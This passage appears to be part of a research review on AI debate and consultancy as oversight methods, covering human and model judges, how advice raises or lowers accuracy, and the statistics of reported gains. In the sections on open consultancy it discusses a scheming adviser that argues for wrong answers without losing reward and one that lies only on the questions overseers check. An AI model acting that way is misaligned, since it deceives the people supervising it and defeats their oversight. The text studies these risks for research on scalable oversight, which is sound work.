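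All five models abandoned right answers less often than people did, and three corrected a larger share of their wrong answers. The models gained less accuracy mainly because they had few wrong answers to correct. Sonnet 4 began with 162 right answers and 28 wrong ones, an accuracy of 85%. If people had started at 85% and changed their answers at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen by about eight points. If Sonnet 4 had started at the people's initial accuracy, it would have gained about four points. These estimates are only illustrative, because the few questions a knowledgeable judge gets wrong are probably harder to correct, but they show that different starting levels alone could produce the apparent reversal between people and Sonnet 4.

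Carro and colleagues give much the same explanation. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the models' training data probably included the relevant facts. They add that the commercial models may be too close to the debater in ability for a fair test.

A higher starting accuracy does not explain why debate did worse than direct answering with the small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B began at 68% to 74%, which left them room to improve, yet all three were less accurate after the debate. Gemma's fall, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Much of the decline came from the judges favouring whichever side spoke first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

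### Giving models false beliefs

To give the stronger models room to improve, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic. This lowered their initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 60.1%, both significant gains and similar in size to the human judges' gain. The other three models' accuracy barely changed on average.

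A model told to believe something false differs from a person who doesn't know the answer. When Sonnet 4 was given the false belief, it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. It may have been keeping to its role instead of weighing the arguments. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt asked the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if given strong enough reasons, which a model could take as conflicting instructions.

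The prompted models' beliefs were also more rigid than those of real people. A person's general belief matched their choice between the specific statements 67% of the time, compared with 87% for a prompted model. In groups of one person and two prompted models, the accuracy gap between judges with true and false general beliefs was about 30 points for people and more than 60 for models.

### Slanted arguments

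Debate helped people judge technical topics and COVID-19 claims, but people also respond to how debaters present a case. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, 297 people judged a debate in which one side used a slanted style, and 174 of them (59%) sided with that debater. The researchers assigned the slanted style to each side about equally often, so the figure would have been about 50% if the style had no effect.

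The slant seems to have helped only the second speaker. In the ordinary debates, where neither side used a slant, 71% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect. When the first speaker used the slant, 67% did. When the second speaker used it, 50% of judges chose the second speaker's suspect, up from 29% in the ordinary debates. Only 72 people judged an ordinary debate, so these comparisons are imprecise, but averaging the slant's effect across both speakers may hide a large difference between them.

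Recognising the slant may have helped a little. The 30% of judges who later identified the slanted side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the other judges had chosen it 63% of the time. But they were no more accurate about the culprit, nor were people with more experience of judging debates.

The results also conflict on whether a developer can rely on confident verdicts. On the technical topics, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. In the detective debates, people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Accuracy in those debates ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story, and on the hardest story a confident judge had probably accepted the misleading case.

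### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Researchers use model judges because people are slow and expensive. In the COVID-19 study, model judges reproduced the human ranking of the two protocols, but not always the size of the gap. Debate beat assigned consultancy with human judges, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B, and two versions of GPT-4o that took on the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of actual participants. The gap was 10 points for people and 19 for Qwen.

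A model can be as accurate as people and still judge many individual cases differently. After debates, ordinary GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%, but Rahman and colleagues found that their verdicts agreed on only 67.9% of cases. Two judges with those accuracies whose errors were independent would agree on about 58%. Adding the personal profiles raised GPT-4o's accuracy to between 77% and 79% but did not increase its agreement with people in debates, so it did not make the model more useful to a developer who wants to predict human verdicts there.

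The detective debates may show a similar mismatch. Liu and colleagues planned to compare people with models but dropped the analysis, though their tables include the verdicts of six models on the four ordinary debates. The models gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 on the two stories where people were right 75% of the time, and 8 out of 12 on the two where people were right 32% of the time. With so few verdicts, the difference could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to assume that models and people find the same debates hard.

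Models are least suitable as stand-ins for human judges when the question is whether a judge should take advice at all. That depends on what the judge already knows, and a model may already know what a person would learn from the debate. On the technical topics, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time before any debate, while people were close to chance. A fairer test would use facts that became public after the judge model's training ended, so that the model wouldn't know the answer either and wouldn't have to be instructed to believe a false one.

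## When AI advice lowers accuracy below answering alone

A judge who can answer most questions alone may lose accuracy by taking advice. This depends on how often the adviser is right and how the judge responds to right and wrong advice.

### The arithmetic of a single adviser

Let *p* again be the share of questions on which an adviser argues for the correct answer, and *a* and *b* the judge's accuracy after right and wrong advice. Overall accuracy with the adviser is then

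*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Advice hurts when this falls below *q*, the judge's accuracy alone. As long as *a* is larger than *b*, the adviser is worth hearing only if *p* is greater than

(*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Using invented numbers, suppose the judge is right 95% of the time when the AI argues for the correct answer (*a* = 0.95) and 30% of the time when it argues for the wrong one (*b* = 0.30). The judge's accuracy is then 0.625 with a consultant assigned to each side equally often, and 0.872 with an adviser that chooses its own side and is right 88% of the time (*p* = 0.88). If debate gives an accuracy of 0.78 whichever side the stronger model favours, it does better than the assigned consultant but worse than the adviser. The adviser does better than debate only when *p* is above about 0.74.

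Whether advice helps depends just as much on the judge's own ability. With the same *a* and *b*, a judge who scores 60% alone gains from any adviser who is right more than 46% of the time, but a judge who scores 84% alone needs one who is right more than 83% of the time.

A low *b* does not by itself show that advice did harm, because the judge might have got those questions wrong anyway. Let *r* be the judge's unaided accuracy on the questions the adviser gets right, and *w* the unaided accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. The change that advice brings is

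*p*(*a* − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(*b* − *w*).

The first term is usually a gain and the second usually a loss. Reporting only overall accuracy mixes the two, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately.

### Open consultancy and open debate

In the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant model chose the correct answer on 88% of hidden-passage questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images. On hidden-passage questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other two types, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, while weaker judges did better with consultancy.

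An open consultant convinced the judges about equally whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judges were slightly less accurate when the protagonist had chosen correctly but caught its wrong choices far more often. Consultancy therefore has the higher *a* and debate the higher *b*, so which protocol gives higher overall accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right. When the adviser is right 88% of the time, one point of *a* offsets about seven points of *b*. At 71%, it offsets only about two and a half.

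A developer who looked only at overall accuracy on the hidden-passage tasks would choose open consultancy and get a judge that rarely notices the stronger model's mistakes. That could be acceptable if the mistakes did little harm, but it would be a bad choice if oversight was meant to find them.

The value of *b* also depends on how the adviser's side is chosen. Judges were worse at resisting wrong advice when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas wrong answers are assigned on easy and hard questions alike. A forecast for open consultancy will therefore be too optimistic if it uses the value of *b* from assigned consultancy.

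Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts from the assigned protocols, so no model chose its side during the exchange. Open debate consists of the same debates as ordinary debate, with one side labelled the protagonist, so its overall accuracy is almost the same. Kenton and colleagues suggest another version in which both debaters choose freely and may argue for the same answer.

### Should the adviser choose its side?

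Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should use open consultancy instead of assigned consultancy as their baseline. In the training he proposes, the adviser picks a side and justifies it, a non-expert judge estimates the probability that the side is correct, and the adviser receives that probability as its reward. For new questions, the developer takes the adviser's pick as the final answer.

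Roger designed the protocol for an adviser that may be scheming (secretly working against its overseers). If the best case for the correct answer to a question is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, an adviser trained to be convincing gets more reward by arguing for the correct answer, whichever answer it prefers. If the two cases are equally convincing, a scheming adviser can choose the wrong answer without losing reward, whereas a randomly assigned side would be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the cases were equally convincing should not consult the adviser at all.

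He also describes cases in which open consultancy would beat debate. In one, true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions are so noisy that a debate on a single question is little better than a coin toss. If true arguments average a tenth of the noise's standard deviation above neutral and false ones a tenth below, the correct side wins about 56% of debates. An open consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by arguing for the truth every time. Another case is a long calculation whose result nobody can foresee. A debater with an assigned answer has no reason to begin an honest calculation that may go against it, but an open consultant can calculate first and then choose a side.

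Roger calls some assumptions of the noise example unrealistic, including the assumption that putting two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either is. He gave a probability of 0.7 that trained open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY, and 0.5 that it would do so on GPQA.

In a reply to Roger, a researcher who had used assigned sides in earlier experiments defended them as a way to measure how much a protocol helps the judge. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, without supervising it at all. Starting from an even split between right and wrong answers removes that option and shows how much information the judge gets from the exchange itself. The researcher, speaking only personally, had not intended a consultant with random sides as a practical way to answer questions, and thought open consultancy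 should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

The even split may also be more realistic than it looks. The same reply points out that developers would probably direct human attention to the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. An adviser that is right on 90% of all questions could be right on only half of those. An adviser that can recognise the questions that matter and lies only on those would be worse than an assigned consultant, because the judge's accuracy on them would be *b*.

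Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 QuALITY comparison, objected that the truth has no guaranteed advantage when a single expert speaks to a non-expert. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept it. In a debate the judge compares the two, so an argument that is persuasive on its own can be weak there. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AI systems, but thought only experiments could show when and for which tasks this starts to matter.

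Later experiments with people give some support to Khan's doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed two-option questions with a language model instructed to argue for a given answer. The model was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. Short hints that only named an answer were no more persuasive when that answer was correct. The questions were mostly about physics and probability, and people in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, so intuition probably often favoured the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, correct answers did have an advantage, but judges still accepted 63% of the wrong answers that an assigned consultant defended.

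### People who beat their assistant

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with an unreliable assistant did better than the people or the assistant did alone. Participants chatted freely with a 52-billion-parameter language model, then answered either QuALITY questions, with a limit of five minutes per story, or MMLU exam questions. The table gives the accuracy of individual people and the model's best result across several prompting methods.

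| | People alone | Best model result | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| QuALITY, timed | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

Copying the model's answers would have given people about 66% accuracy on both QuALITY and MMLU. They scored roughly ten points higher by deciding when to trust it. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story. On MMLU, some asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation each time, so that an earlier mistake would not affect later answers.

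The result comes from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task for scoring so well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). People who do this well alone are the most likely to lose accuracy by using an assistant that is right two-thirds of the time, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to observe cases where help fails.

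Bowman and colleagues' participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor facing an open question never does. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, such feedback made a large difference. With it, people trusted an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them more often than the always-right one (48% versus 38%). Bowman and colleagues' participants improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so continued learning explains little of their success. Early feedback could still have taught them when to be suspicious.

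### People who did worse than their assistant

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, investigated whether this success would hold on subjects people knew little about. They first reanalysed the earlier conversations. On MMLU, conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and a second dataset showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspected that people had answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes rarer as models improve. The pattern is only suggestive, because harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. It was also absent on QuALITY, where people could check the model against the story.

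For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. The assistant, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. They answered each question, talked with the model for as long as they liked, and answered again.

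People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but remained significantly below the model's own 75%. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, so *b*, their accuracy in those cases, was about 38%. Their overall accuracy then implies that *a*, their accuracy when the model was right, was about 82%. Compared with copying the model, they gained nine points by rejecting its wrong answers but lost 13 by rejecting its right ones.

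Some of those nine points had little to do with the judges' skill. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed that it contradicted itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that lies consistently.

Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the gain from first to final answer did not differ significantly between the groups. But the participants who saw the arguments were more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. This resembles the result for open debate, but without the matching loss when the model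 was right.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people searched the web without AI help and scored 73%.

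The unaided group had only ten people, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. The AI's answer could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy by several points. The spread of scores is more informative. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the same answer seems to have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards the model's 75%.

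Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who verified one true statement in a wrong answer may have taken it as support for the whole answer. Some of the effect could instead come from the questions, if web searches tend to mislead people on the same ones GPT-4 got wrong.

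### Gains and losses in newer studies

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on the questions where GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was correct and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not significant. Weighting these gains by how often the model was right gives almost exactly the overall gain of 9.9 points. Advice did not lower average accuracy even where the model was wrong, probably because people alone did so badly on these items that they had few right answers to lose. The model's second suggested answer may also have helped them when the first was wrong.

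Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data on people who gave a judgment before and after seeing AI advice, and found that misleading advice reduced performance in both art and dermatology. In a hypothetical example, if wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 points on a fifth of the questions, accuracy would have to rise by more than four points on the other four-fifths for the advice to help overall. The art participants who resisted wrong advice best also tended to do worse when the advice was right, so being suspicious of all advice would not solve the problem.

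*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports larger gains from AI assistance in reviewing default judgments, which are court rulings against a party that has not responded. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. Assisted reviewers accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more accuracy from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. For most requirements, they were at least as accurate as the AI alone.

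### Deference, displaced reasoning and equal ability

Adopting an adviser's answer without testing it lowers accuracy only when the judge alone would have done better than the adviser. The human judges in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues scored 55% before any advice, so they would have improved by always deferring to a model that was right 75% of the time. A participant excluded from Bowman and colleagues' study scored 84% on MMLU and would have lost almost 20 points by always deferring to the model in that study. The risk grows if people trust AI advisers more readily than human ones. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

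Advice can also displace the judge's own reasoning without supplying a wrong answer, as the list of research points did in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. People with and without the list saw the same answers from GPT-4. Those with the list moved just as far towards the wrong answers but less far towards the right ones. More deference would have moved them further towards the right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the list split people's attention between their own line of inquiry and the model's, and experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to guide research productively. The disadvantage appeared in the first wave of participants but not in the second, who received a bonus for each correct answer, so it may depend on motivation. Among model judges, gpt-oss-20B checked less once it had a critic to read, which may be another case of displacement.

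The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse if the AI presented its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. Some of their own participants asked for facts and definitions first, to avoid believing a false answer too early.

Giving the judge something definite to check could limit both deference and displacement, but it can also lead the judge to reject correct claims. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers an organiser who tests an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If one of ten requirements is violated, twenty random checks would miss it about 12% of the time. But if the organiser makes a mistake on 2% of checks and rejects the schedule at the first failure, a valid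 schedule has only a 67% chance of passing all twenty. More checks would catch more bad schedules but also reject more valid ones, which raises *b* and lowers *a*.

A judge as able as its adviser can lose accuracy without unusual deference or distraction, because it has so little to gain. Suppose judge and adviser are each right on a share *q* of two-option questions, make independent errors, and give no sign of how sure they are. When they agree, the judge keeps the answer. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the judge can do no better than a coin toss. Its accuracy is

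*q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*,

the same as before. It can improve only by telling which of the two is right when they disagree, and any bias towards the more fluent argument makes it worse. Two copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, which leaves fewer disagreements to learn from.

This probably explains much of the loss for Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged closed-question debates between copies of itself, and it may also have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4's decline on the technical topics. Near-equal ability cannot explain Gemma 7B's losses, because its advisers were much stronger. A judge can also be too weak to use good arguments. Elasky and colleagues report that debate improved on their baselines only when the judge was above a certain capability level.

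## Statistical strength of the reported reversals

Many of the gains and losses reported for debate are only a few points, a difference that an experiment with a few hundred questions can produce by chance. A ranking reversal is harder to establish than a single gain because it depends on two gaps.

### Margins of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. A judge's measured accuracy then differs from its true accuracy by an amount that depends on which questions happened to be in the sample. If the judge is right on a share *a* of *n* questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of that discrepancy, is

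√(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*).

Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task in their 2024 comparison. With that many questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 62% to 78%.

The measured difference between two protocols includes the noise in both measurements. If the measurements are independent and have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of their difference is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). The table gives the resulting margins of error, in plus or minus percentage points, for judges who are about 70% accurate.

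| Quantity | Questions | Protocols independent | Results correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under one protocol | 128 | 7.9 | n/a |
| Gap between two protocols, one task | 128 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| Gap, three hidden-passage tasks pooled | 384 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Gap, five closed tasks pooled | 640 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Change in the gap between the two task types | 384 and 640 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

The last column is usually closer to the truth because Kenton and colleagues ran every protocol on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower accuracy under both protocols being compared, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared effect. Noise comes only from questions on which the judge is right under exactly one protocol. If these make up a share *d* of the *n* questions and the two accuracies are similar, the standard error of the gap is about √(*d* / *n*). If the results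 of two protocols with 70% accuracy were independent, *d* would be 42%. If *d* is only 20% on the 640 closed questions, the margin of error falls from 5.0 points to 3.5. Pairing results by question helps less on hidden-passage tasks, where a judge who answers alone is mostly guessing and so is about as likely to be right on hard questions as on easy ones.

Kenton and colleagues used the pairing to test significance. They randomly swapped the two protocols' results on each question, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one. In most experiments they also asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third, which narrows the confidence interval by about 18%.

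Other features of such experiments widen the margins of error. Kenton and colleagues calculated their error bars as if the questions were independent, but several QuALITY questions can concern the same story. Allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large on DROP, one of the reading tests that Miller examined, but only 1.1 times as large on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, a reported margin of 5 points should be between 8 and 12.5 points.

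### Testing the change in the gap

Gemini Pro 1.0 did significantly better with debate than alone on hidden-passage tasks, but not on closed questions. This does not show that the task type changed the effect of debate. For example, if debate added 7 points on hidden-passage questions and 4.5 on closed questions, only the first gain would be significant under the independent margins in the table. But the two gains would differ by only 2.5 points, well within the 8.2-point margin for that comparison.

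The right test is an interaction test, which checks whether the difference between the two gains is distinguishable from zero. Elasky and colleagues published intervals that allow it. With the gpt-oss pair, debate was 5.0 points more accurate than open consultancy in mathematics (interval 1.8 to 8.1) and 1.3 points more accurate in programming (−0.4 to 3.1). The difference is 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. The evidence that the task changed debate's advantage is therefore borderline, although the gain is clearly significant in mathematics and clearly not in programming.

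Kenton and colleagues plotted the accuracies in the nine-task study instead of listing them, so the test can be applied to only one of the four judges, Gemini Pro 1.5. With debate, this judge did significantly better on hidden-passage tasks and significantly worse on closed questions, both at the study's 5% level. Each accuracy gap is therefore at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. With standard errors of 3.3 and 2.6 points, the two gaps must differ by at least 11.5 points, more than the 8.2 needed for significance at that level. The *p*-value of the interaction is at most about 0.006, and it stays below 0.05 when multiplied by four to allow for the four judges.

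No such shortcut exists for the other judges. GPT-3.5's *p*-value on closed questions implies a gain of roughly 4 to 5 points, depending on how strongly the protocols' results are correlated. Debate would have had to help GPT-3.5 by about 10 to 14 points on hidden-passage tasks for the experiment to show that the gain shrank when nothing was hidden. For Gemini Pro 1.0, the closed-question result implies a gap of 3 or 4 points, which is too small for this experiment to distinguish from zero.

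The image result is even less informative. It comes from one judge and 128 questions, so a *p*-value of 0.11 corresponds to an observed gap of roughly 6 to 9 points. That gap could still be due to chance, even though it is larger than the statistically significant gain for GPT-3.5 on closed questions.

A single statistical model of all the verdicts would use the data better. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes a model that estimates an effect for each system compared and treats questions, or groups of related questions, as a random sample. The same approach could include protocol, judge and task type, and directly estimate how much a protocol's effect changes between task types.

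### Four judges and one low p-value

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct answering on closed questions for four judges. The smallest *p*-value in debate's favour was 0.037, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. A correction is needed because, when there is no real difference, one test gives a *p*-value below 0.05 one time in 20, but the chance that at least one of four independent tests does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Bonferroni is the simplest correction. It multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests, which raises 0.037 to 0.148.

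The Holm correction is less strict. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 both did worse with debate on closed questions. Even if both had *p*-values below 0.037, GPT-3.5's would be the third smallest, and Holm would multiply it by two, giving 0.074. GPT-3.5's gain is therefore not significant after correction, whatever the order of the *p*-values.

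This does not show that the gain was zero. The correction guards against picking the best of several results, so a reader who cared only about GPT-3.5 from the start could reasonably use the uncorrected figure.

Ranking models also involves many comparisons at once. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public MMLU comparison of nine models, which form 36 pairs. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

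### Intervals for the proposer-critic experiments

Elasky and colleagues (2026) report their experiments on code and logic in enough detail to check their claims. Their score, macro-F1, is not an average over questions, so the simple formula for the standard error does not apply. They use a paired bootstrap instead, which draws problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size. It then scores both protocols on the new set and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval. Scoring both protocols on the same problems each time keeps the benefit of pairing.

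The table gives the differences in macro-F1 points, with 95% intervals. The last column compares the answer by itself with the answer plus the critic's opening assessment, so it is the closest to a test of debate against a judge deciding alone.

| Stronger model / judge | Problems | Debate minus open consultancy | Critic's opening minus bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 976 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) |
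| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 120 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 119 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 975 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 988 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) |

The three large gains over consultancy remain significant after the Holm correction. The weakest, for Opus, has a *p*-value of 0.003 before correction and 0.009 after. By the same calculation, the critic's opening also helps significantly on those three pairs. Elasky and colleagues made about 30 comparisons and did not correct across all of them. Multiplying the uncorrected Opus *p*-value by 30 would give 0.09, but this is a harsh standard for one of five main comparisons.

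The difference between the pairs is also statistically significant in an interaction test. Debate's gain over consultancy is 12.6 points greater for the larger Qwen pair than for the gpt-oss pair, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Both pairs worked on the same programming problems, so neither the choice of task nor the sample of problems can easily explain the difference.

A power calculation shows how large a true effect must be for an experiment to detect it reliably. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 to allow for chance variation in the estimate. Elasky and colleagues give standard errors of about 1.2 points for gpt-oss and 1.7 for the smaller Qwen pair. They therefore describe those two results as ruling out gains larger than about three to five points, not as showing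 that debate had no effect.

The same calculation for the nine-task study gives about 7 points on the pooled closed questions if the protocols are independent, and 5 if they disagree on a fifth of the questions. If debate had a true benefit of three points, Kenton and colleagues would probably have missed it. Under the second assumption, detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,700 questions. Miller's example, which uses graded scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts, needs 969, and he advises that new tests contain at least 1,000.

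Repeating each debate can partly make up for a shortage of questions. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Errors that more questions would not remove

An estimate with a narrow confidence interval can still be wrong, because the interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for mistakes in the answer key or an unlucky choice of prompt.

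The number of tasks matters as well as the number of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from broader notions of performance. Kenton and colleagues' closed questions come from five tasks, and their hidden-passage questions from three. If debate's true gain varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 11 points instead of 8 when generalizing to other tasks of the same two types. Unlimited questions from the same eight tasks would reduce it only to about 7. The study had only one task with images, so it cannot separate the effect of images from the peculiarities of that task.

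Changing the prompt can shift results as much as changing the protocol. With a simpler judge prompt, debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which is outside the original 95% interval. The simpler prompt also lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores by 2 to 7 points under every protocol. Formatting errors probably caused part of this drop. In debates, the share of verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%, apparently because the deleted instructions had also helped the judge format its answers. The intervals in the table above don't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompt.

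Wrong labels leave a ranking of protocols unchanged only if the errors are random. If a share *e* of two-option labels is wrong at random, every true difference between protocols shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so with 10% wrong labels a five-point gain would appear as four. On BigCodeBench, however, the faults worked against debate. One test required three output files with identical names, which no file system allows in one folder. Both debaters wrote code that gave each file its own name, the judge approved it, and the test marked it wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the benchmark with language models, which found 1,231 faults and rated 927 of them serious enough to affect a verdict. They also dropped two other datasets, APPS and Omni-MATH, because of poor labels.

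Saturated tests, on which models are already nearly perfect, leave too few mistakes to compare. For example, if a judge answers 122 of 128 questions correctly and a debate corrects all six mistakes without introducing new ones, the improvement is barely significant (*p* = 0.03). If the debate corrects only five, the improvement is no longer significant (*p* = 0.06). Elasky and colleagues found that their models had saturated ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the first version of ARC.

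Some judges favour the answer in a particular position, which can also distort a comparison. According to Kenton and colleagues, when Khan and colleagues showed their judges only one order, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that preferred the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was. Khan and colleagues' main results avoid this by averaging both orders. Kenton and colleagues randomised the position and found no significant change in accuracy when they ran both orders, which suggests that randomising is enough if the only concern is average accuracy.

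Length is a harder problem, since a judge may mistake a longer argument for a better one. Kenton and colleagues limited the number of words in each speech, but this did not make debate and consultancy equal in total length.

Finally, the same experiment can give different results when repeated. Chandrahas notes that a model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models, because models choose their words partly at random. Training also varies, and two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models. This second kind of variation does not affect the comparisons by Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, who tested protocols without training the debaters. If a study trains only one model per protocol, adding test questions cannot separate the effect of the protocol from random variation in training.

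NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for testing language models. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and advises evaluators not to generalise a score beyond the test's intended scope.

### Which reversals are firm

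The reversal for Gemini Pro 1.5 is well supported for the tasks and models in the study. Its two gaps have opposite signs, both are significant, and the change between them remains significant after correction for testing four judges. But the judge was the same model as the debaters, so the result is good evidence that debate can hurt a judge with no stronger adviser, but weak evidence about debate's effect on a judge advised by a stronger model.

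Debate's gain over direct answering when the judge can't see the story is also statistically firm. Khan and colleagues' model judge gained 28 points, and the margin of error would be about 19 points even if that figure rested on only the 47 questions of their human experiment. Their human judges also gained 28 points, with a margin of error of about 22 under the pessimistic assumption that all verdicts on the same question agree. But the proposer-critic results show that debate doesn't always stop helping once the judge can see everything. On three pairs of models, a critic's assessment clearly improved on the answer alone.

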